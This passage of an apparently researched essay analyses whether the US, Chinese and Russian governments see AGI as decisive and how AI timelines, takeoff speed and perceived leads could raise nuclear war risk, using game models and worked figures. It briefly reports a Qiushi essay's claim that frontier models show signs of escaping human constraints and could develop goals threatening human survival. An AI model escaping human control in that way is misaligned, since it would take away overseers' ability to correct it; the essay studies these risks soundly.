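American statements about superintelligence are even harder to interpret. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". So when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "SI" should not be autonomous in major military actions, he was using the administration's preferred name for AI in general. Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest in Shenzhen,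 but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they did not discuss what it meant.

That month, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that the United States would resist measures that stifled its development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The same month, he remarked that superintelligence "may be too super" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). In the first comment, he treats AI mainly as an industry to protect, but the second suggests some worry about losing control of it. Neither suggests that he expects a rival's AGI to leave the United States helpless.

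Bessent gave a more concrete reason for staying ahead, calling the lead of American labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. This is a serious security concern, but it is about present harm and a lead that the United States would have to keep renewing. He also said that China was probably many years behind in building its own advanced chips, which suggests he did not think a Chinese victory was close.

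The US government's dealings with its own AI companies are inconsistent too. Zhou (2026) gives a Chinese view of them in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (roughly, "From Technological Change to Global Governance"). Zhou writes that the United States is adjusting its long-standing hands-off policy and tightening state control. As evidence, Zhou cites Bessent's efforts to get leading AI companies to put about 5% of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government, and the $500 billion Stargate plan for data centres. But Zhou also notes that the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic and other leading companies supply-chain risks, and sees a deep contradiction within the government over who should control AI.

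A 5% stake would give the Treasury money but not control of a lab. Labelling a developer a supply-chain risk pushes it away from the armed forces, whereas the Manhattan Project recruited the best physicists. In *AI #170*, the commentator thezvi described American AI policy as "maximally ad hoc" after the White House indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI in 2026. Such improvisation is consistent with disagreement within the government about what AI is, and would be odd if all its members thought they were in a contest that would decide the country's future.

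The American government wants to lead in AI, and some of its members may expect the leader to win permanently. But its policies still allow for export revenue, corporate profits and the sharing of models. The Wire China judged in 2025 that the Trump administration was more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor but still described AI as a contest that only one side could win. That language has since grown stronger, and policy has only partly matched it.

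### China's plans and spending

China's main AI policy, the AI Plus initiative, aims to put AI into industry, science, public services and daily life. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025, with a target of 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive around 2030 would not usually measure its success by how many people use AI.

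In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke pointed out that the policy document never mentions AGI. He said the government understood AGI's importance but put more emphasis on spreading AI and making it useful. He added that the document doesn't mention chips either. Chips are one of the government's highest priorities, and China has spent heavily on them for years. The document could have omitted AGI for the same reason it omitted chips, so leaving AGI out is weaker evidence that the government gives it low priority.

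Spending is harder to hide completely, and the public figures are modest. In January 2025 China's government set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Even if the government spent it all in one year, that would be a tenth of what a Chinese Manhattan Project would cost. The largest commitments have come from companies. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years, mostly for cloud computing that it can rent to customers. These totals are a minimum because they leave out some AI spending by local governments and the armed forces.

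Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for H200 chips because China was trying to build its own chip industry. If China's leaders thought AGI was a year or two away and would be decisive, they should want every good chip they could get, from any supplier. Giving up computing power now to be independent later makes sense if they expect the contest to last for decades. But they may also distrust American chips, or know that their companies can smuggle in better ones or rent them abroad.

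So far the state has also let Chinese companies release the weights of their leading models. Zhou lists three such models from 2026, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, all released with full weights that Americans can download and study. This may soon change. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering restrictions on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such restrictions would move China one step up the scale of evidence, though a fear of cyberattacks could explain them just as well.

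China's security officials already treat AI as a military matter. In April 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, listed the technology contest between great powers among six kinds of threat to the country, according to Trivium China (2026). Chen wrote that the use of AI in the war with Iran, for tasks such as combining intelligence and recognising targets, showed its tremendous impact on future warfare. These are uses of today's AI, and an official could be very worried about them without having any view on whether AGI will end the contest.

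### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") by Qing Yuan (2026). The essay states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that this could even threaten human survival.

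Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs reports Sheehan's reading along with several reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The essay doesn't call for slowing AI down. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a "burst" of intelligence, without implying an AI that repeatedly improves itself.

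The warning is one sentence in a long essay, in a paragraph on dangers that cross borders. Qing Yuan also discusses faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and military command systems that shorten decision times so much that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. On 27 November the journal's website ran a shorter article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), that repeated the warning word for word, so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

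It also follows a line that Xi Jinping had already set. In a July 2026 speech, he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and called for AI to remain under human control at all times. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, added that a horse without reins might turn wild. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) mentions an official safety framework that warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried researchers at Anthropic.

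China's plans for regulation fit this pattern. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Safety rules slow developers down, so a government racing desperately would be reluctant to impose them, while one that feared losing control of its AI or its AI companies would want them soon.

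Qing Yuan fears an AI that no country controls, and for the risk of war, that matters more than how strongly the essay expresses the fear. Qing Yuan proposes cooperation, beginning with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The essay never claims that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, though it does say that AI is reshaping the international balance of power and blames "individual countries" for imposing repeated export controls and forming exclusive clubs.

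As Hendrycks and colleagues argue, fear of an accident can still be a reason to sabotage a rival's project. The essay makes that motive somewhat more plausible in China than it was a year ago. That fear also gives China a reason to be careful with its own projects and a possible subject for an agreement with the United States.

### Racing or following

Many specialists think that China is keeping close to the frontier without trying to reach superintelligence first. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an escalating US–Chinese race to AGI powerful but misleading, and says that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, concludes that people connected with the United States built and promoted almost all of that story (cited in Rendall and colleagues). Some of them believe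 it, while others, including technology companies that want lighter regulation, may be exaggerating the threat. Chinese state media also reject the story, as in the *Beijing Review* opinion piece *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang, 2026), but a government that was racing would have reason to deny it.

China may emphasize adoption by choice or because of constraints on its industry, and the two explanations have different implications. An essay in American Affairs suggests that China has made a sincere bet that the country that uses AI most widely will benefit most. If so, its leaders don't think being first to AGI is decisive. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the emphasis partly to government policy and partly to the constraints on Chinese industry. A company that can't get enough chips to build the largest models has to compete on something else, whatever it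 believes about AGI. If constraints are the main reason, China might join a race to AGI as soon as it had the chips.

Chinese developers are also more interested in AGI than official plans suggest. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese work on machines that improve themselves, often by acting in the physical world through robots. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but don't yet take superintelligence seriously, and warns that this could change quickly.

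A follower might be able to copy AGI within a year, so the argument for a permanent lead usually depends on the more capable systems that could come after it. Someone who expects AI to level off at roughly human ability has little reason to think that being first will secure such a lead.

Outsiders' claims about Chinese intentions deserve some suspicion in either direction. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes conversations with clever people in the AI industry who admitted they weren't experts on China, then defended an American strategy that depended entirely on what China would do. The *Qiushi* essay and the labs' talk of self-improvement also make it too simple now to say, as experts insisted for years, that neither China's government nor its labs take AGI seriously.

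China is still best described as following the leader closely. This is good evidence that it does not hold the stronger belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins permanently. A government that believed this would have to overtake the leader or stop it, and China has not visibly tried to do either so far. The main alternative explanation is that China has no choice, because it lacks the chips to overtake the United States and considers sabotage too dangerous. In that case, its restraint depends on being able to keep up, and its leaders might change their minds if the gap began to widen.

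### Russia and the other nuclear states

In September 2017 Russian president Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". This is one of the clearest statements by any head of state that leadership in AI would be decisive. He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. Russia's 2019 national AI strategy named creating "universal (strong)" AI, another term for AGI, as an aim of basic research.

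Russia's actions since then don't match the remark. Its leading models, from companies such as the state-controlled bank Sberbank, are well behind those of American and Chinese developers. Sanctions have made advanced chips hard to get since 2022, and the war in Ukraine takes much of the money and many of the skilled people that a serious programme would need. More recently Putin has presented AI as a question of sovereignty and warned against dependence on foreign models, which is a much smaller ambition than ruling the world.

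Russia's AI programme is too weak to win a race to AGI, but Russia still matters to the risk of nuclear war. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, so it would have the most to lose if AI made nuclear weapons useless. Its 2024 nuclear doctrine lists missile defences and precise conventional weapons among the dangers its deterrent is meant to counter. Russian leaders would probably see a threatening AI in the same terms, and worry more about a new American defence or a way of finding their missiles than about AGI itself. They could fear either of those without believing that AGI was near.

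The other nuclear states show little public sign of the stronger belief. Britain has a government institute that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and France has courted investment in data centres. Both are American allies and would have little reason to attack an American project. India concentrates on affordable computing and practical uses. Pakistan and North Korea are too far behind to compete, and they mostly fear their neighbours and the United States. Israel has attacked several nuclear programmes, but none of its regional enemies is close to AGI.

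### How close each government is to a reason to attack

China is the most important case because it is the state that falls behind in the usual scenario. Its leaders would have a reason to attack only if they held all three beliefs that Patell and Guest describe: that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use that advantage to end China's independence.

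Public evidence suggests China's leaders are readiest to accept the third belief. Chen's list of threats includes "hegemonic coercion", and official writers routinely accuse the United States of using technology to hold China back. The *Qiushi* essay leaves the first belief open. The second looks weakest, since Zhou and many other Chinese commentators say the technical gap is narrowing.

In the bargaining model's worked example, even with no danger of nuclear war, an attack was worthwhile only if there was more than about a 22% chance that AI could bring a decisive advantage, that the United States was on course to get it, and that it would abuse it. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is an 80% chance that the United States would abuse such an advantage, but only a 30% chance that it is on course to get one. They would then have to be about 93% sure that AI could bring a decisive advantage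 for an attack to be worthwhile. Believing that China is catching up is therefore almost enough by itself to remove the motive to attack.

The United States is in a different position because it is ahead. If its leaders thought the first country to build AGI would win permanently, they would mainly have reason to hurry and to restrict China's access to chips. They would have reason to attack only if they also expected China to overtake them or to end an American monopoly. Bessent's remarks suggest that the administration expects neither soon. People outside the government have advised preparing strikes on Chinese data centres, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has taken this advice.

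A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation argues that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence the way AI executives do. That is probably still right, but the statements of autumn 2026 make it less certain than it was a year earlier. Each government may also misread the other. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States is trying to win permanently if they take Trump's slogan, the Action Plan's talk of dominance and Zhou's account of state control at face value. American officials who read *Qiushi* might likewise conclude that China has begun to plan for an intelligence explosion.

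Public sources reveal little about secret planning. Newspaper readers in 1964 knew almost nothing about American plans for attacking China's nuclear programme, and historians reconstructed them from files the government released decades later. Chinese and Russian archives from the same period are still largely closed.

The silence is therefore only weak evidence that no government is planning an attack. Suppose an observer is 20% confident that a government sees AGI as a decisive prize and has begun to plan around it, and that such a government would keep its plans secret 70% of the time. Finding no trace of such plans should lower the observer's confidence only to about 15%. Very few people would also make the decision. In China it might depend largely on Xi's private beliefs, and a journal article by someone else is a poor guide to those.

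## How timelines, speed of takeoff and perceived leads change the risk

Leaders who take AGI seriously still have to guess when it will arrive, how quickly it will improve after that, and which country is ahead. Their guesses about timing would mainly affect when any peak in nuclear risk comes and how long it lasts, while their guesses about takeoff speed would mainly affect how high the risk gets. Their guesses about who is ahead would also affect how high it gets, as well as which state is likelier to attack.

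### Short and long timelines

Suppose the baseline risk of nuclear war is 0.5% a year. In one case, AGI is two years away and leaders are so alarmed that the risk is ten times the baseline until it arrives. In the other, AGI is fifteen years away and the risk is only three times the baseline. The total hazard is 0.10 in the short case and 0.225 in the long one, so the chance of nuclear war before AGI is about 10% in the short case and 20% in the long one. The long case is more dangerous despite its lower annual risk because the risk lasts longer.

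This comparison understates the risk in the short case because it leaves out the other thirteen years. If the risk drops back to 0.5% a year once AGI exists, those years add 0.065 and bring the total to 0.165, so the short case is still safer, but by less. If the risk settles at about 1% a year instead, the two cases are equally dangerous. Hurrying towards AGI therefore reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk afterwards is not much higher than it is today. Kreps's case for faster progress, in Perry World House and RAND's collection, depends on that condition and on how much haste raises the yearly risk.

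The length of the wait can also affect how high the risk climbs. A government that expects AGI in two years has time to raise alert levels and buy decoys, but not to build submarines. With fifteen years, it could make its forces much harder to destroy. If such measures brought the risk in the long case back to the baseline after ten years, the total hazard would fall from 0.225 to 0.175, almost the same as in the short case.

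Agreements take time too. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. When they met again in Shenzhen six months later, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. At that pace, the two governments might have a working hotline within two years, but probably not a treaty with inspections.

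The approach period begins when leaders come to believe that AGI is near, which may be long after engineers do. If AGI arrives in 2029 and China's leaders start to worry in 2028, the dangerous period lasts a year. If they start to worry in 2027 and AGI still hasn't arrived many years later, the period could last for decades, although the fear would probably fade after enough predicted dates had passed. If AGI repeatedly seems close but doesn't arrive, nuclear risk might have several small peaks instead of one large one.

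### Whether states would race at all

Timelines also affect whether governments choose to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice as a simple game. Two countries each pick a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The winner receives A and the loser B. If they pick the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict.

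A country that accelerates alone improves its expected prize by:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If this gain is larger than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, neither country has a reason to start racing while the other holds back. But if both are already racing, neither has a reason to slow down alone, because that would reduce its chance of winning without sparing it the cost.

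Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 25%. A country then gains 1.5 by racing alone, before subtracting c. If c is 1, each country gets 7 if both hold back and 6 if both race, but a country that races alone gets 7.5, so both race. If c is 2, a country that races alone gets only 6.5, so both can keep holding back.

Abraham and colleagues then extend the game to many rounds. Each round has a fixed chance of bringing AGI, and until it arrives, both countries earn an interim return on their AI. They find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely in any one round, because the interim returns then matter more. In the example with c at 1, if a country earns 0.1 more per round by holding back than by racing alone, mutual restraint is stable only if the chance of AGI is below about 17% per round. If a round lasts a year, that means an average wait of at least six years, so a government that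 expected AGI within two years would race.

The same condition gives the opposite result if racing pays better in the meantime. This is plausible when companies make money from each new model. Suppose c is 2 and a country that races alone earns 0.1 more per round. Restraint is now stable only if the chance of AGI is above 17%, because the danger has to be close enough to outweigh the immediate profit. Short timelines can therefore discourage a race if leaders think a rushed AGI would be very dangerous.

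In another version, the countries can punish cheating. Both hold back until one accelerates, and from then on both race. This can sustain restraint when AGI is distant, as long as each government can detect cheating and both countries are better off in the meantime holding back together than racing together.

Neither country in the game can attack the other, so the game can explain why states might race but not why they might fight. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge other simplifying assumptions: both countries share the same beliefs, the chance of AGI doesn't grow as research advances, and the runner-up can't gain more by following than the winner gains by leading.

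*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-round game between the United States and China. The two countries end up sabotaging each other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

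Repeated play can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' game but increases the danger in Root's. One likely reason is that an extra round gives patient countries more to lose by cheating in the first game, while in Root's it gives rivals another chance for sabotage. Both studies find that fear of a shared disaster can make cooperation possible. Neither estimates how likely war is, and their results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured.

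### Fast, slow and in between

Takeoff might be most dangerous at a moderate speed. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week, rivals might learn of it too late to respond. If it took thirty years, they could copy each advance and nobody would gain a decisive lead. A takeoff of months to years would give a rival time to see what was happening and reason to expect permanent defeat.

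Whether such a dangerous range exists depends on the size of the lead. A dangerous takeoff must be long enough for the rival to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out, but short enough for the lead to be decisive. The table shows which takeoffs would be dangerous if a decisive lead has to be at least half as long as the takeoff, as in Bostrom's example of a twelve-month takeoff with a rival six months behind.

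| Leader's lead | If the rival needs 3 months to act | If the rival needs 9 months to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3 to 4 months | None |
| 6 months | 3 to 12 months | 9 to 12 months |
| 2 years | 3 months to 4 years | 9 months to 4 years |

The dangerous range is narrow or doesn't exist in a very close race, and it extends to several years only if the leader is far ahead.

A very fast takeoff may not be safe, because a rival can act before it begins. Leaders who expect only a week's warning have a reason to act while they still can. RAND's study of preventive attack, as Clark quotes it, also finds an attack more likely if leaders expect rapid change. But many leaders would hesitate to risk a war over a forecast rather than something their spies had seen.

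The other weakness is that a country whose AI became superintelligent in a week would still need much longer to build the hardware for a disarming strike. Until then, its rivals could still use their nuclear weapons or threaten to, so the danger might peak shortly after superintelligence instead of disappearing.

The claim that a slow takeoff is safer has better support. Powell's bargaining condition implies that if war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a settlement fails when power shifts by more than about 11 percentage points between one round of bargaining and the next. Suppose takeoff steadily reduces a rival's chance of winning a war from 50% to zero. If the two governments can revise their settlement every three months, it can hold if takeoff lasts at least 14 months or so. If each revision takes a year, takeoff has to last about four and a half years. The danger of a given takeoff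 speed therefore depends partly on how quickly governments can negotiate.

The 10% figure fits a limited attack better than a nuclear war, because a nuclear war would destroy far more and so give both sides a stronger reason to settle. A slow takeoff also does little to reduce the danger of misjudgement in a crisis or of a dispute over Taiwan, and it gives those dangers more years in which to cause a war. It probably makes the peak in risk lower but longer.

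### Close races, wide leads and mistakes

In a close race, the country slightly behind can still hope to win, so it has little reason to start a war. This can change quickly if its rival makes a breakthrough. A wide lead gives the follower more reason to attack, but mainly while the lead is growing. Once the gap stops changing the balance of power, waiting no longer weakens the follower, and the two sides can settle on terms that reflect that balance. The leader has the most reason to attack when its lead is large but shrinking.

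Governments can act only on the lead they perceive. Suppose a lead of twelve months would be decisive and the true lead is six. If the follower's estimates have a typical error of three months (one standard deviation), there is about a 2% chance that it wrongly sees a decisive lead. If secrecy doubles the error to six months, the chance rises to 16%. With the larger error, a government that made an independent estimate every year for five years would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm.

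If the true lead is eighteen months, better information instead raises the risk of attack. The follower almost always recognises that the lead is decisive when its error is three months, but fails to do so 16% of the time when the error is six months. Secrecy therefore helps protect a state with a decisive lead, but it endangers a state with a modest one, which could avoid an attack by showing how small its lead is.

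The leader can misjudge the gap too. If it thinks it is barely ahead when it is far ahead, it may cut corners on safety and tighten export restrictions, which its rival could take as preparation for domination. If it thinks it is far ahead when the race is close, it may ignore its rival's warnings until it is about to lose its lead.

Some experimental evidence suggests that perceived leads matter less than this reasoning implies. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers ran the games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about how far a rival great power had integrated AI into its national security system. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

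That result is a reason not to assume that leaders will respond to every sign of a lead. But the games concerned the AI of 2023, and few players would have expected it to make their nuclear forces useless. In RAND's later exercises, players who expected the first state with AGI to gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. The difference suggests that a lead in AI alarms people mainly when they think AI can decide the contest.

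### Theft, copying and endurance

Stealing a model can eliminate a lead overnight, but the thief may soon fall behind again, because it doesn't get the data centres needed to run the model and the leader keeps improving its own. A thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power can run only about a tenth as many copies, which would matter a great deal in a takeoff driven by AIs doing research. A follower can also copy the leader by hiring its staff, reading its papers or training on its models' answers.

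If a follower expects to copy AGI soon after its rival builds it, coming second looks much less like a permanent defeat. But the leader may become more anxious, because it could lose its advantage before using it. Easy copying would therefore reduce the risk of an attack before AGI and might increase the risk of one just afterwards.

A follower could also win without copying anything. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that winning depends on the net benefit a country accumulates over time from using advanced AI. Accidents, misuse and unemployment would reduce that benefit, so a country that manages these problems better could overtake one that developed the technology first.

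Suppose two countries each gain 10 units a year from advanced AI. The leader starts two years earlier but loses 5 units a year to accidents and disruption, while the more careful follower loses only 2. The follower's total passes the leader's a little over five years after the leader began.

Jackson says that even a modest advantage in resilience could have this effect in plausible scenarios between abundance and catastrophe. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to get AGI will have an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Jackson gives a reason to doubt that the advantage would endure, and if leaders believed him, they would have much less reason to fight over who finished first.

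Jackson's argument works only if the leader lets a long race continue. A country with a real decisive strategic advantage could use its first two years to disable its rival's AI projects, and the rival's better safety record wouldn't prevent that. The argument therefore applies best to the economic side of the race.

### How fast AI is advancing

Recent evidence points to shorter timelines than most experts expected a few years ago. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a skilled person would need for tasks that AI completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this "time horizon" is now doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

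AI does worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for takeoff, since choosing what to research next takes judgement too.

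The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase is much easier for AI from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth overstated progress.

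METR also looked for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

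Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

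In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the strongest objection to predictions based on these trends, comparing them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's measure gave time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

When the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold error means a delay of only about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

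### The gap between the United States and China

The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best public American ones. Wildeford and Delaney put the gap at about six months in 2025. When the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a developer six months behind the leader has models that can handle tasks about a third as long.

The American lead may be larger than it appears from public models. American companies have stronger unreleased models, and Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that these companies can use far more computing power on their own AI than outside users can. But Chinese companies may also be holding models back, so the true gap is hard to know.

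The gap could grow if only American companies speed up. Suppose Chinese developers begin six months behind and keep to the old pace while American ones advance 1.9 times as fast. After a year, the Chinese developers would need about 17 months to reach the level American developers had reached by then. At 1.4 times, they would need about 11. If AI speeds up Chinese research just as much, they will stay six months behind.

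JPMorganChase believes China's leaders are betting that adoption and scale will matter more than frontier capability. If so, being six months behind at the frontier may not worry them much. A 17-month gap would be harder to tolerate, especially if it was still widening.

METR's report on Anthropic shows how hard it may be for China to judge the American lead. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. A Chinese official can therefore learn that an American company has roughly doubled its pace, but not exactly how, or whether the gain will last. The official has reason to raise their estimate of the American lead but can't make it much more precise, which increases the chance of a false alarm.

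### When experts expect AGI

Published AI forecasts differ by decades, partly because they predict different milestones. For example, AI that can automate AI research might still be unable to do many other jobs. The table compares several forecasts.

| Source | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | AI leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Research there is plausibly close to fully automated | End of 2027 |
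| METR (February 2026 model) | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Survey of 2,778 experts in 2023 | Even chance that AI can outperform people at nearly all tasks | 2047 |
| Kreps (2025) | Full AGI | 2040 to 2055 |

The later dates mostly come from older forecasts, and progress since then counts against them. Todd's dates come from extending a trend in one company's data, and Naam's figures are a reason to doubt that the trend will hold outside benchmarks. A date in the early 2030s for nearly automated AI research looks more plausible than either extreme, but nobody can rule out 2028 or 2040.

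The range is so wide that governments can't prepare for only one timeline. The Pentagon's committee on AGI is due to report in January 2027. If Todd is right, that will be less than a year before AI takes over most of the research at a leading American company. If the 2023 survey is right, the United States will have time to build new submarines, negotiate several treaties and hold five more presidential elections first.

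## Nuclear risk after transformative AI arrives

Nuclear risk peaks before AGI only if the annual risk falls afterwards, though it needn't fall to today's level. If the annual risk rose from 0.5% to 2.5% during the approach to AGI and then settled at 1%, it would have peaked before AGI but would still be twice its starting level.

Whether nuclear risk falls depends mostly on who ends up with AGI and whether nuclear deterrence survives it. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND, describes eight futures. They differ in whether one actor or several develop AGI, and in whether the outcome strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both or halts AGI development. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, tested them in 26 interviews,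 and gave no probabilities. The scenarios include little about nuclear weapons, but their assumptions give some idea of how nuclear risk would change in each.

### If one state pulls far ahead

In the scenario "The New '90s", American companies build AGI in close partnership with their government. Everyone else is more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China gains the lead by spreading AI through its society and exporting surveillance technology, while disinformation and unemployment weaken the United States.

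Neither scenario requires the losing side's nuclear weapons to stop working. In the 1990s the United States had no equal, but Russia still had thousands of warheads. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. American dominance had made a deliberate war less likely, but war could still have started by mistake.

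A decisive strategic advantage would go further, because its holder could stop its rivals from retaliating. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. War between nuclear powers would end once only one of them had weapons it could use. The leading state would first have to destroy its rivals' weapons, make them useless or force the rivals to give them up. The rivals would probably see some of this coming, and would have a strong reason to threaten nuclear war while they still could.

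Suppose this transition takes a year and carries a 10% chance of nuclear war. At a steady 0.5% a year, it would take about 21 years to reach the same cumulative risk. If nuclear war then became impossible, the century as a whole might be safer, but the annual risk would have peaked after AGI arrived.

The leading state might also leave its rivals' weapons alone. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that a country could use an early lead to claim resources in space and dominate other countries without any military action. Its rivals would keep their deterrents, and the risk of nuclear war would depend on how they responded to their decline.

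Even a complete monopoly on nuclear weapons might not be permanently safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI-controlled armed forces could make coups easier, so rival factions might fight over the only arsenal left. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also warns that very rapid progress could severely weaken checks on power between and within states. The end of nuclear rivalry could therefore come with a dictatorship that nobody could remove.

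### If several states have comparable AI

RAND's "Cold War 2" scenario is the clearest case of continued rivalry. The United States and China build roughly equivalent AGI, each tries to deny the other chips and research, and both deploy autonomous ships, submarines and aircraft around Taiwan. The United States loses its clear military edge, and neither country thinks it can safely slow down.

Nuclear deterrence could recover from this, as it did when both superpowers acquired secure forces in the 1960s. But it would have to keep recovering if AI kept producing new weapons. Suppose a new weapon that threatens nuclear forces is invented every 20 years and the defender needs four years to respond, so deterrence is in doubt 20% of the time. If AI makes research ten times faster, a new threat appears every two years. That share stays at 20% if the defender also responds ten times faster. It rises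 to 50% if the defender responds only four times faster, and if the defender responds only twice as fast, deterrence is always in doubt.

Defenders might well be slower, because AI can speed up research much more than it can speed up people and institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. In their scenario, scientists test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering fission, nuclear close calls happen more than once a year, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the actual negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

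Leaders in a real crisis would still need days to argue and bargain, but they would have less time between crises to learn how the latest weapons behaved. Attackers would also face delays, because they would have to build and deploy whatever their AI designed.

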